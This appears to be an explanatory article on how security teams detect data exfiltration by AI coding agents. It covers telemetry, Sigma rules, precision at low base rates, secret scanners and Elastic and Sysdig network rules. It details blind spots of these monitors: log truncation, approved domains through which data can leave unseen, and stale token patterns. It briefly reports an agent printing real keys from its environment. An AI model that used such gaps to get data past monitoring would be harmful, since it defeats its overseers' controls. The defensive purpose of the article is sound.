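# Detection rules for data exfiltration by AI agents: how they are written, how they lose coverage and how they are tested

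## What a detection rule can see when an AI agent sends data out

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of the environment where it belongs. Security teams have long monitored employees and intruders for it, and now also monitor AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a shell, a browser or a programming interface. A coding agent, for example, reads a developer's files, runs commands on the developer's machine and fetches web pages, so it can both access data and send it out.

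Much of this monitoring relies on detection rules, which are hand-written conditions on recorded events (telemetry). A rule raises an alert when an event meets its condition. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the telemetry and runs the rules over it, and analysts in a security operations centre decide what to do about the alerts. A rule can match only events that some part of the system has recorded, so what it can detect depends first on the records an agent leaves behind.

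### One web request and its records

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a program cannot reach a payment service. The agent opens a configuration file that contains the service's address and a secret, meaning a password, key or token that grants access to whoever holds it. The agent then runs a command that sends the secret in a web request. Most of the records look the same whether the request goes to the payment service, which needs the secret to identify the customer, or to an address that should not receive it.

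The agent's own software produces the record closest to the task. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the telemetry documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes two events for a tool call. The `tool_decision` event records the outcome of the permission check and the source of the decision. The `tool_result` event records, after the tool runs, its name, whether it succeeded, how long it took and the size of its input and output in bytes. By default, neither event contains the command. An administrator has to set `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` to get commands and arguments, and even then the field for tool arguments cuts off any single value after 512 characters. A separate setting controls whether prompts are logged. Niemi of Elastic Security Labs points out that all of this telemetry is opt-in, so a company receives none of it without configuring it first.

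Below the agent, the operating system can record each program start, with its command line and parent process, and each file opening. It can also record the name lookup, which finds the numeric address behind a domain name, and the connection to that address. Much of this information is already available on an ordinary computer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a detector for unapproved agents on Windows that sends no packets. It reads the process table, the table of network connections, the cache of recent name lookups, the registry and the file system.

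The content of the request is harder to get because web traffic normally travels under TLS, the standard encryption for the web, so a network monitor can record the destination, timing and volume but not the text. The text is readable on the machine itself, just before encryption. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places probes on the two library functions that a program uses to send data for encryption and receive it after decryption. Each captured piece can hold about 128 KiB, and the probe has to be attached at the right entry point for the particular agent.

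| Layer | Record in the example | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | A shell command ran and succeeded; its text, if an administrator has switched that on | What the command itself started |
| Process | Program, command line, parent process | The developer's request |
| File access | Path of the configuration file and the process that opened it | What the file held and where it went next |
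| Name lookup | Domain name of the destination | Whether any data followed |
| Connection | Numeric address, port, time, often volume | The text, under encryption |
| Content | The request with the key in it | Often the whole record, since few systems capture plaintext |

No single row can distinguish the harmless version from the harmful one with certainty. The domain name comes closest, but only if someone has listed the payment service as a legitimate destination. A stronger judgement requires considering the rows for the task, the file and the destination together.

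Joining the rows takes work because of what *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls a "semantic gap" between tools that record an agent's instructions and tools that record its effects on the system. AgentSight links the two by checking whether a process is a child of the agent, whether an action followed a model response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether file names, web addresses or commands in the response match what the system then did. Bao and colleagues object that such links break when the effect comes hours later or from a process outside the agent's process tree. They instead attach an identifier to the files and connections, though they have not yet measured how often those identifiers end up on the wrong event. In practice, administrators face simpler obstacles first. For example, Claude Code's events do not name the machine on which a session ran, according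 to Anthropic, so an administrator who wants to match them against that machine's process records has to add the name by hand.

### Rules, blocks and classifiers

Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, define a detection rule as a standing query, meaning a pattern over log-record fields that the SIEM tests against every incoming record. They study Sigma, an open format with a large public collection of rules, which teams translate into the query language of their own SIEM. One rule they print covers certutil, a certificate tool that comes with Windows. It matches when the command line contains the option `-encode` and the program either has a path ending in `certutil.exe` or has the original file name `CertUtil.exe`. The rule's description mentions data exfiltration, since encoding a file can be a step towards sending it out. Another field lists legitimate use as something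 that will also trigger the rule.

The rule also specifies its log source, Windows process creation, so it can never fire on a machine that does not log when processes start.

A rule for the payment example might require that the process descends from the coding agent and that the destination is not on an allowlist, a list of permitted ones. It would alert on the harmful request, but also on every unlisted documentation page the agent opened. The rule's author might therefore want to require that the agent had read a file with secrets a moment earlier. But that read is in a different record, and an ordinary Sigma rule tests each record separately. Sigma's specification gained correlation rules, which relate several records, only in August 2024.

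An alert doesn't stop a tool call, so the data may be gone by the time the alert appears. Claude Code can block a tool call before it runs, in which case the log contains a `tool_decision` with the value "reject" and no `tool_result`. A wrong alert takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, while a wrong block interrupts a developer's work, so teams can use much broader conditions for alerts than for blocks.

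A person writes the condition in a detection rule, whereas a trained classifier learns it from examples. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that uses both approaches for agents that run on Google's platform. One detector reports the launch of a remote file-copy tool inside the agent's container, the isolated environment in which the agent runs. Another reads database audit logs and reports when an agent has saved the organisation's data outside the organisation. Two more pass Bash and Python code to a machine-learning model, which classifies the code as malicious or not. A classifier can also check an action before it runs and block it. Claude Code has one in its automatic mode, and when the classifier blocks a call, the log can record the category `data_exfiltration`. Anthropic cautions that a partial outage of this classifier can show up as extra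 blocks, so the number of blocks is not a reliable measure of exfiltration attempts.

Teams still write conditions by hand despite such models, partly because anyone can check a rule. Its text determines whether a given record raises an alert, and an analyst who has to justify a decision can point to the field that matched. *Detecting Shadow AI* makes this a design goal by requiring every finding to include the evidence behind it, so that the analyst and the user can both follow it. A team can also write a rule the day after an incident from a single example, whereas a classifier would need many. Security operations centres do use machine learning, but mostly after the rules have produced alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes tools that classify, rank and group those alerts. These tools don't change the rules themselves, and the paper reports research in which unspecific rules are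 a main source of analysts' unnecessary work.

### Why agents are harder to watch than ordinary programs

An ordinary program does roughly the same things every day. A payroll application opens its database, writes its reports and connects to the bank, so a rule can treat anything else as unusual. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, and the same instruction can lead to different steps the next time. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "find and fix the bug in the authentication module", which may lead an agent to read files, compile code and run tests in no preset order. They call static filters brittle for this reason. A filter that watches only `git`, the usual tool for managing versions of code, records nothing if the agent gets the same result with other programs.

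Several of Google Cloud's conditions are more informative for some kinds of agent than for others. One detects a shell started by a process that does not normally start shells, and another detects a compiler launched inside the container. Either event is worth investigating if the agent answers customers' questions about invoices, but coding agents routinely start shells and compilers.

The second difficulty is that the agent already has permission. An agent launched under a user's credentials inherits that user's authority over files, tools and network destinations. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents on shared scientific computers, but it also applies to a developer's laptop. Login checks succeed because the credentials are valid, and access checks succeed because the user may read the file. These checks confirm who is acting but don't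 compare the action with the task. Older rules could often use a failed login or a refused file access as a first sign of trouble. The payment example has no such sign because the developer is allowed to read the configuration file.

Li and colleagues would instead write conditions that declare what the task permits (which folders, which destinations and how much data) and report anything else. This removes the need to foresee every harmful action, but someone has to keep the declaration up to date as the work changes from hour to hour.

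### Ten events in a million

Three measures describe how well a rule separates harmful events from harmless ones. Recall is the share of the events it should catch that it does catch. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The first two describe the rule's behaviour on each kind of event, while precision also depends on how common the harmful events are, which statisticians call the base rate:

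precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a company's agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of which are exfiltration. These numbers are invented, but a low base rate is realistic. A rule with a recall of 90% catches 9 of the 10. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alerts from the other 999,990 actions. Only 9 of the day's roughly 1,009 alerts are correct, so the rule's precision is about 0.9%. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 84 hours.

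Perfect recall would catch all 10 events but raise precision only to 1%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million, less than a hundredth of its original value. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection in general in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor.

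Companies seldom release measured alert figures from their security operations centres. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, obtained 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, covering 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022. The centre averaged about 134,000 alerts a day in the first part of that period and about 25,000 in the second, after it had improved its rules and begun to block some sources automatically. Automation handled 45% of the later alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine, or roughly 1,500 each.

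For the 14.4 million alerts of the later period the researchers also worked out causes:

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack (the attacker got in or did damage) | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

A benign trigger is an alert raised when a rule matches exactly what its author intended, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. In interviews for *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that practitioners attribute most of their supposed false positives to benign triggers. The harmless version of the payment example would be a benign trigger, because the agent read a key and sent it out as it was supposed to. A benign trigger counts as a false positive under the definition above because the event was harmless, but the rule has no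 error to correct.

Precision in the table also depends heavily on what counts as a correct alert. It is 0.01% if only true attacks count, 27% if failed attempts also count, and 76% if benign triggers count as well. A precision figure for a rule is therefore unclear unless it comes with the definition used. The number of alerts also doesn't show the number of attacks. A single compromise in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, apparently almost all of the 1,114.

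These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, leave out alerts from the computers themselves, and end in mid-2022, before coding agents were in general use. They show what a queue can look like, but a company cannot use them to predict how many alerts its agents will cause.

In the same data, 4 of the 11 true attacks during the period could not be detected from the network alerts. Yang and colleagues add that failed attempts and benign triggers make the labels for training a classifier less reliable, which is another reason classifiers have not simply replaced rules.

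### Nominal and effective coverage

Security teams often describe their defences by coverage, usually measured against ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Nominal coverage is the share of those techniques that have at least one detection rule. It is easy to compute because Sigma rules carry the technique's number as a tag.

People trust the tags more than they should. Rule authors assign them, and Dhananjeyan and U found no process that checks a tag against what the rule matches. One rule that detects failed attempts to open the Windows services database is tagged with a technique for listing application windows. Of the 3,110 rules in the main collection, 348 have no technique tag. The collection covers 329 techniques, but 84 of them have only one rule each. A bad edit to that rule would leave the technique with no working detection, though the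 tag would still mark it as covered.

Effective coverage is the share of real or staged exfiltration events that lead to an alert someone acts on. An event counts only if four things happen in order.

The system has to log the event. In the payment example, this fails if nobody has switched on command details or if the product stops producing the event. Anthropic has withdrawn one of Claude Code's events, `safety_event`, and no setting in current versions restores it, so a rule that reads it will not fire. The SIEM then has to parse the record, putting each value into the field where the rule looks for it. According to Anthropic's documentation, some storage systems can lose the text of a prompt because the field names `prompt` and `prompt.id` collide. The rule then has to match, and an analyst has to act on the alert soon enough to matter. In the compromise of November 2021, the first alert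 came at 03:44 and an analyst cut off the machine at 07:11. Across the centre's records, discoveries peak between eight and ten in the morning, when people arrive at work.

If each condition has a probability, given that the earlier ones hold, effective coverage is their product. With invented values of 0.95 for logging, 0.9 for parsing, 0.8 for matching and 0.7 for action:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.48

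Each value looks high, but more than half the events get no response. A team that tests its rule on clean sample records would measure only the 0.8 and might report it as recall. Recall from the event to the alert is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.68.

The order of the conditions also affects how to interpret an absence of alerts. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes that a monitor record separately whether it could observe an event and whether anything matched. If the source was working and nothing matched, the monitor records the event as "unobserved", which does not prove that it didn't happen. If the source was down, the monitor records "unknown". Most SIEM dashboards would show both cases as zero. The proposal is conceptual and includes no measurements.

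The four values also affect one another. An analyst who gets 1,000 false alerts a day acts on a smaller share of the true ones, so a noisy rule lowers the last value for every rule that feeds the queue. Narrowing a rule can therefore raise its effective coverage. Suppose a team adds an exclusion, a clause that stops the rule from alerting in a stated circumstance. Using invented numbers again, matching falls from 0.8 to 0.7, but the share of alerts that someone acts on rises from 0.7 to 0.9 because the queue is shorter. Effective coverage rises from 0.48 to 0.54.

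## Secret scanners: rules for strings shaped like credentials

In the payment example, the harmful request and the harmless one both contain the key. A secret scanner searches text for such keys, whatever process wrote the text. Developers have mostly used scanners to find credentials saved by mistake in source code repositories. Security teams can apply the same rules to the code an agent writes, its tool calls and the requests it sends.

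A scanner can compare a string with a known token format, measure how random the string looks, or check with the issuer whether the credential works. Many products combine all three methods.

### Patterns for known formats

Suppose the payment service issues keys such as `pay_live_T4mZ9cQx2LwB7rKf8HsN3vGd`. Both the service and the key are invented. A scanner can find these keys with a regular expression, a compact notation that describes a set of strings:

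`\bpay_live_[0-9A-Za-z]{24}\b`

| Part | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `\b` | A word boundary, the point where a letter, digit or underscore meets any other character or the edge of the text |
| `pay_live_` | Exactly these nine characters |
| `[0-9A-Za-z]` | One digit or one unaccented letter |
| `{24}` | Exactly 24 of those in a row |
| `\b` | Another boundary, so that a longer string does not match |

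The prefix rules out most false matches. Plenty of harmless strings contain 24 letters and digits in a row, but few start with `pay_live_`. Older tokens often had no prefix. GitHub (2021) explained that many of its own were 40 hexadecimal characters long, which made them indistinguishable from SHA hashes, the fingerprints that identify versions of code. GitHub's *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021) announced a new format with a larger character set and a prefix for each type of token, such as `ghp_` for personal access tokens. The open-source scanner Gitleaks can therefore find a personal access token with the short pattern `ghp_[0-9a-zA-Z]{36}`, which Semgrep reproduces in its public rule registry.

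When a token has no distinctive prefix, a scanner can require the issuer's name to appear nearby, but this can still produce false positives. In an example from *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023), the scanner TruffleHog reported `add-a-file-using-the-`, part of a web address in GitLab's documentation, as a GitLab token because it had a suitable length and the word "gitlab" was close by.

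### Entropy for unknown formats

A pattern cannot find a token whose format nobody has written down. Scanners therefore also look for strings that seem random, usually by means of Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i, and the sum runs over each distinct character in the string. The result is in bits per character.

- In a string of one repeated letter, that letter has p = 1. Since log₂ 1 = 0, the entropy is 0.
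- In a string of 20 different characters, each has p = 1/20, so the entropy is log₂ 20, or about 4.3.
- A Git commit hash, which identifies one saved version of a project, has 40 characters drawn from only 16 symbols. If all 16 were equally common, the entropy would be log₂ 16 = 4. Forty characters don't divide evenly among 16 symbols, so a real hash scores a little less, typically about 3.7.

*SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a scanner with a default entropy threshold of 3.5. A commit hash would exceed that threshold on entropy alone, although it gives nobody access to anything. Every repository contains one for each saved version, and Basak and colleagues found many of them among the false alarms of the tools they tested. Raising the threshold to 4 would exclude commit hashes, but also every real secret written in hexadecimal.

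The formula counts characters and ignores their order, so the first 20 letters of the alphabet score as high as 20 different letters picked at random. Ordinary names in code can score high for the same reason. Basak and colleagues print a random-looking string of 47 characters and the string `ThisIsAReallyLongString`, and both score about 4.1. Short passwords score low even when they are random. A string of n characters cannot score above log₂ n, so no password of 11 characters or fewer can reach 3.5.

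For these reasons, scanners tend to use entropy as a fallback, with further conditions. SecretSifter, for example, filters out build hashes, style-sheet names and other known sources of noise.

### Live verification

For the remaining check, the scanner sends the issuer a small request with the string as the credential. If the issuer accepts it, the credential works. If the issuer refuses, the string may be an expired or revoked key, or a placeholder from a manual.

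Checking which detected secrets are valid can shorten an analyst's queue considerably. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. Only 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid, and those are the ones to revoke first.

Each issuer needs its own query, and scanner maintainers have to keep every query correct. The scanning company GitGuardian tightened its check for two Microsoft Azure services so that it reports a key as valid only if the answer comes from the service in question (*Detection Engine Updates Version 2.169*, 2026). In July, Truffle Security (2026), which makes TruffleHog, corrected a check that had treated replaced Grafana credentials as still valid. The same release stopped the scanner from cutting Dropbox tokens short before testing them. A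 shortened token would fail the test even if the full one worked, so an analyst might have dismissed a real leak.

The query also needs network access to the issuer, which a closed environment may not allow. A team that uses planted credentials has to exempt them from the query, because it would count as a use and raise an alert.

### Measured accuracy

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners, five open-source and four proprietary, on SecretBench, a benchmark of 818 public repositories. It contains 97,479 candidate strings, which were found with 761 regular expressions and labelled by hand. Only 15,084 were true secrets, of which 4,457 were distinct.

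| Scanner | Alerts | Correct alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,721 | 1,292 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 21,047 | 46% | 88% |
| "Commercial X" | 86,607 | 21,674 | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 32,277 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 5,426 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 4,777 | under 1% | 67% |

The other three tools had a precision of 5% or less. Recall in the table counts a secret as found if the scanner reported it anywhere in the repository. When the researchers required the right commit, file and line, Gitleaks still had a recall of 86%, but TruffleHog fell to 31% and GitHub to 3%. A developer who wants to delete every copy of a key needs a scanner with high recall on this stricter measure.

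The researchers then read 50 false alarms and 50 missed secrets from each tool. Many false alarms came from patterns that were too general, such as one that accepted any name ending in "key" or "token" and so reported `testkey`. Even a specific pattern accepted a dummy payment key made of repeated 1s. Entropy checks also flagged commit hashes. The tools missed secrets because they used faulty regular expressions, lacked rules for some services, or skipped some file types. For example, ggshield skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, but HTML was among the five file types with the most true secrets.

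The benchmark probably makes pattern-based scanners look somewhat better than they are, since it could only include secrets that matched at least one of the 761 expressions. The scanner versions are also several years old. Newer evaluations use different material, so their figures don't show whether any one scanner has improved.

Gorijala tested scanners on 198 values that one organisation's web applications had delivered to browsers. TruffleHog had a precision of 89.9%, against 6% in the older comparison, and a recall of 35.9%. SecretFinder had nearly the same recall but produced 1,402 false alarms, compared with 8 for TruffleHog. Gorijala's own scanner had a precision of 86.8% and a recall of 79.8%, but Gorijala developed several of its rules with knowledge of the credentials in that organisation, and 40 of the 198 values are identifiers that are not secret by themselves.

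Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, compared Gitleaks, TruffleHog and Mishra's own scanner on 400 generated credentials of ten types. Gitleaks found 80% or 90%, depending on how Mishra generated the examples of one type, and TruffleHog found 60%. Each scanner detected either all 40 examples of a type or none, so the test amounts to ten observations per scanner. No difference in recall was statistically significant, so Mishra declines to rank the tools. TruffleHog ran without live verification. It missed an Amazon access key when scanning it alone but always found it when the matching secret key was in the same file.

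On 292,527 lines of real code from four projects, Gitleaks raised 0.21 false alarms per 1,000 lines and TruffleHog raised 0.23. Most came from Mishra's own project, whose rule table and test files are full of strings shaped like credentials. Gitleaks raised 12 false alarms across the other three projects, and TruffleHog raised 27.

A language model can separate real secrets from harmless strings among the candidates that patterns produce. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.985 for a small model trained on this task. The test set had 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings, so patterns alone would have had a precision of 50%. Only about 15% of candidates in SecretBench are real, and the share may be far lower in an agent's traffic, which would reduce the model's precision.

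### When an issuer changes its tokens

Even an accurate rule stops working when the issuer changes the credential's format. For example, an early rule for OpenAI API keys, in GitLab's *Adding open AI Token rule to Secret Detection*, matched `sk-` followed by 48 letters or digits. OpenAI later made project keys the default, and these begin with `sk-proj-`. The old pattern cannot match such a key from the beginning because the hyphen after `proj` is not a letter or digit.

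*Update OpenAI detector* (rgmz, 2024), a change proposed to TruffleHog on 17 May 2024 and merged on 5 June, added coverage for the project keys and another new kind for service accounts. GitGuardian's *Detection Engine Updates Version 2.133* (2025) added a detector for a new format of project key on 27 February 2025, and another for administrators' keys. GitHub (2025) updated its OpenAI detector in August 2025 to increase recall, and GitGuardian added OpenAI's platform access tokens a year later. The developers of three scanners were therefore still revising their rules for one issuer long after the prefix had changed, and a company was covered only if it had installed the right update.

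GitHub changed its own tokens again in 2026. On 24 April, it announced that the tokens it issues to installed apps would grow from 40 characters to about 520 (GitHub, 2026). The prefix `ghs_` would stay, followed by an app number, an underscore and a signed block of data. GitHub warned that patterns such as `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}` might no longer match. In guidance published on 15 May and corrected on 26 May, GitHub (2026) recommended `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9\.\-_]{36,}`, which covers both formats. Because this pattern allows full stops, it also matches the one after a token at the end of a sentence, and a live query with that extra character would fail.

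Neither change would show up in nominal coverage, and the rule's own tests would still pass, because they contain examples in the old format.

Some issuers change their formats to make scanning easier. Vercel's *Introducing new token formats and secret scanning* describes tokens that are easier to recognise and that Vercel revokes automatically when they appear in public code. The build service Bitrise made a similar change and advises customers to replace tokens from before November 2024, since these may not be in the format that GitHub can detect. GitHub's *Secret scanning expands default pattern and push protection support* listed the two Bitrise patterns in April 2025. GitGuardian added detectors for them a year later, in *Detection Engine Updates Version 2.162* (2026).

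New services cause the same delay, because at first no rule exists for their credentials. On 20 November 2026 GitGuardian (2026) released seven more detectors and updated others for current key formats. Coverage can also differ between editions of one product. In August, Truffle Security (2026) added 16 detectors to its paid edition, most of which had been available only in the free one.

A new pattern usually consists of a few lines, with one or two example credentials as a test. Mishra found that such tests miss errors that depend on the surrounding text, because the example is nearly always in quotation marks. To look for these errors, Mishra generated credentials from each rule's regular expression and placed them in up to twelve settings, such as a configuration file, a web address or a function call. When code passed the token directly to a function, Gitleaks missed six of the nine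 credential types it normally detected. The patterns for those six allow only certain characters after a token, which do not include a closing parenthesis.

Mishra's own scanner had a different fault. Suppose the service in the invented payment key example starts using hyphens and underscores in its keys, and a maintainer changes the character set to `[0-9A-Za-z_-]`. About one key in 64 will now end in a hyphen. Neither the hyphen nor the quotation mark after it is a word character, so there is no boundary for the final `\b` to match and the scanner misses the key. Five of the scanner's rules had this weakness. Mishra's first repair fixed it but broke two of the rules in another setting, which Mishra discovered only by running the tests again.

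### From stored code to what an agent sends

A scanner that gains a new pattern can search a repository's old files with it, but much of what an agent produces is not kept. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that secrets can leak in temporary outputs that nobody stores in a form a scanner could read later. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code for agents. It reports credentials in plain-language instructions, environment variables and printed output that becomes part of the model's input. According to the paper, existing detectors do not cover these channels.

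In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode worked on small programs that Dhuri wrote for the study. A regular expression searched the code they added for literals that looked like secrets and flagged 29. Dhuri read them all and found that 28 were made-up passwords or request numbers in test files, such as `correct-password-1234`, and one was a username beginning with `adm_`. None was in application code.

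Gemini CLI wrote the code behind 25 of the 29 alerts while working on access-control tasks, where tests almost always need a password. Nineteen alerts came from runs where the agents had a rules file that forbade credentials in source code, compared with four from runs with no rules file. A team that counted alerts might conclude that the file had made matters worse, but Dhuri found no real secrets in the flagged code. For the same reason, the result can't show how many real secrets the expression would have caught.

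Dhuri's test software had mistakenly left real keys for four AI vendors in every agent's environment, and in one run OpenCode listed that environment and printed all four. None of them appeared in requests to the study's mock service. A search of the added code would miss keys that appear only in printed output, so catching them requires scanning tool output as well.

Scanners can also check what agents publish. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 matches for the format of an API key, from 101 agents. A match is not necessarily a working key, as Dhuri's 29 literals show.

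A scanner that reads logs can check only the part of an agent's tool calls that the logs keep. One of GitHub's new tokens is about 520 characters long, but Claude Code logs at most 512 characters of an argument value. The recommended pattern would still match the beginning of the token and raise an alert, but the scanner could not check with GitHub whether the incomplete token is valid. A scanner that examines each call separately also can't match an Amazon access key with its secret key if the agent reads them in different calls. Patterns also fail to match a secret once its text has been transformed.

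A working key in a repository is usually there by mistake, but programs often send one in a request to log in. SecretSifter can scan outgoing requests if the user turns this on, but an alert for every key it found there would flag a great deal of normal traffic. For known formats, the rule can be narrowed using the prefix, which identifies the issuer and therefore the address where the key belongs. A rule could ignore a `pay_live_` key sent to the payment service and raise an alert if the same key went anywhere else. A string flagged only by the entropy check doesn't identify its issuer, so the rule needs another way to check the destination.

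## Elastic and Sysdig: rules for outbound traffic from coding agents

A rule on outbound traffic (network connections and data leaving the monitored environment) can check a destination without reading the request. It uses the process, name-lookup and connection records from the payment example. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) found that network records show leaks that checks on an agent's text miss.

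Researchers have published little on controlling this traffic. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026) sorts 39 papers into 17 categories and puts only one under network control, compared with six under access control and five under isolation. That one paper proposes a filter for messages between agents, not a detection rule. The count may be slightly too low, because Rashidi gave each paper a single category and used isolation for a system that confines browser agents by controlling their web requests. Rashidi's listed search terms also include "sandbox" and "access control" but nothing about networks.

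Much of the public detail therefore comes from vendors. Elastic sells a SIEM and Elastic Defend, a sensor for individual computers, and publishes many of its detection rules. Sysdig sells monitoring software built on Falco, an open-source engine that applies rules to system events. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither reports recall or a false-positive rate.

### Which program opened the connection

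The simplest way to recognise an agent's traffic is to check the name of the program that opened the connection against a list. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025), a rule for Macs, lists 38 names, such as `claude`, `Cursor` and `ollama`. Five of them (`npx`, `bunx`, `pnpm`, `yarn` and `deno`) are general tools for running or installing JavaScript, so the rule can also alert on a developer who uses no agent.

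A list of names doesn't cover connections that an agent opens indirectly. To download a file, a coding agent often starts a shell, which starts a program such as `curl`, and the connection record then names `curl`. To attribute the connection to the agent, a rule needs the process ancestry, which is the chain of programs that started one another:

`claude → zsh → curl → connection`

A rule in Elastic (2026) uses process ancestry to link alerts from the company's endpoint sensor to agents. The rule first collects the identifiers of agent processes that recently started another program. It then looks for these identifiers in the recorded ancestry of every process with an alert, so the agent can be several levels above the process that caused the alert. If two different detections occur below the same agent process, the rule raises its own alert with the highest severity, "critical". Each search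 covers only the last nine minutes, so detections an hour apart don't count together.

### Destinations, volumes and name lookups

Elastic's rule on unusual domains matches only when the destination domain is not on an allowlist and is new, meaning it has not appeared in the previous seven days. The rule doesn't track domains separately for each machine, so if one developer's agent contacts a site on Monday, the site no longer counts as new when a colleague's agent contacts it on Tuesday.

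Elastic's *Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It lists services that people can misuse to move data or control a machine, including file hosts, text-sharing sites and tunnel services. It alerts on a connection to one of them when the combination of machine, program and domain has not appeared in the previous seven days. The rule applies whether or not an agent is involved, but it covers only the listed services.

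A volume rule compares the amount of data sent with the usual amount. Elastic's *Data Exfiltration Detection* includes machine-learning jobs that learn what is normal from the data and look for unusually large transfers to particular regions or to external devices. A related rule, *Potential Data Exfiltration Activity to an Unusual IP Address*, runs every 15 minutes over the last six hours of results and alerts when a job's anomaly score reaches 75, a threshold set by a person.

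Rules on DNS lookups check which domain a program looked up, even if no connection followed. Elastic's *Ollama DNS Query to Untrusted Domain* does this for Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own computer. The rule has low severity because a lookup alone shows only that the program requested an address. Elastic's *Network Activity to a Suspicious Top Level Domain* advises analysts to check whether the domain fits the program's role.

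Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain* (2025) flags endings such as `.top` and `.xyz` because legitimate AI services use established ones such as `.com` and `.ai`. This reasoning fits coding agents less well, because they contact whatever sites their tasks involve as well as their vendor's service. The rule also depends on which domain lookups the sensor records. In one published version, the condition for Linux lookups is missing, and Elastic left a comment to add it when those events become available.

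### One rule and three events

The following invented rule combines ancestry, destination and volume:

```
for each connection from the developer's machine:
    if a coding agent is among the process's ancestors
    and (
            ( the domain is not on the allowlist
              and no agent contacted it in the last 7 days )
         or agents on this machine have sent over 35 MB today
        )
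    then raise an alert
```

Agents on this machine send an average of 20 MB a day, with a standard deviation of 5 MB. The team used this baseline to set the limit at 35 MB, three standard deviations above the average. Before the three events below, the agents have sent 12 MB.

| Event | Domain | Sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent installs a Python package | Python's package registry, on the allowlist | 0.1 MB | No alert |
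| The agent uploads a test report to the company's cloud storage | Storage provider, on the allowlist | 8 MB | No alert |
| The agent uploads the same report to a file host | Not on the allowlist, not contacted before | 8 MB | Alert |

All three events have an agent among their ancestors, and the day's total is only 28.1 MB, so the result depends only on the destination. The third event could still be harmless if the developer asked for the upload because a customer uses that file host.

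A package install can also raise an alert, because some packages fetch further files from their developers' own sites, which may be new. Sysdig's *Falco Changelog 2025* (2025) lists a rule for outbound connections during an install with pip, Python's package installer. An ordinary install has to contact a package registry, so such a rule is of little use unless it ignores the registries.

The upload to cloud storage raises no alert whatever the report contains, as long as the day's total stays under the limit.

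### Why an allowlist gives partial protection

Elastic's allowlist has grown from 69 entries when the company published the rule on 4 December 2025 to 106 in version 7. The original list lacked `claude.ai` and `chatgpt.com`, so an AI application could raise an alert by contacting its own vendor's website. It included `*.pypi.org`, which covers subdomains of Python's package index, but not `pypi.org` itself. Version 5 had 99 entries, including all three missing domains. The newest entries in version 7 include addresses through which agents use the workplace services Linear, Notion and Slack.

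Each domain added to the list removes false alerts, but it also stops the rule from alerting on anything an agent sends there. Elastic's current list includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.cloudflarestorage.com`, where any customer can rent storage, and `github.com` and `gitlab.com`, where anyone can open an account. An agent can therefore send data out through an approved service. The connection record contains the domain but not the account, so an upload to the company's own project looks the same as one to a stranger's.

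Two of Elastic's rules treat some domains in opposite ways. The agent rule's allowlist covers Google Drive through `*.google.com`, but `drive.google.com` is also on the other rule's list of suspicious web services. Both lists also cover `gist.githubusercontent.com`, which serves text that people share through GitHub. Both classifications are reasonable, because employees use these services every day and can also send data out through them. Running both rules restores some of the lost coverage, though the web services rule alerts only on a combination of machine, program and domain that is new that week. Its notes also suggest exceptions for cloud storage that the organisation uses often, which would remove that coverage again.

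A team can narrow an entry if the domain includes the customer's name. For example, it could permit only `acme-builds.s3.amazonaws.com` (an invented address) instead of everything under `amazonaws.com`. This doesn't work for GitHub, because the organisation's name comes after the domain, in the encrypted part of the request. The rule would need the agent's tool-call record or the unencrypted request.

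### How a baseline goes stale

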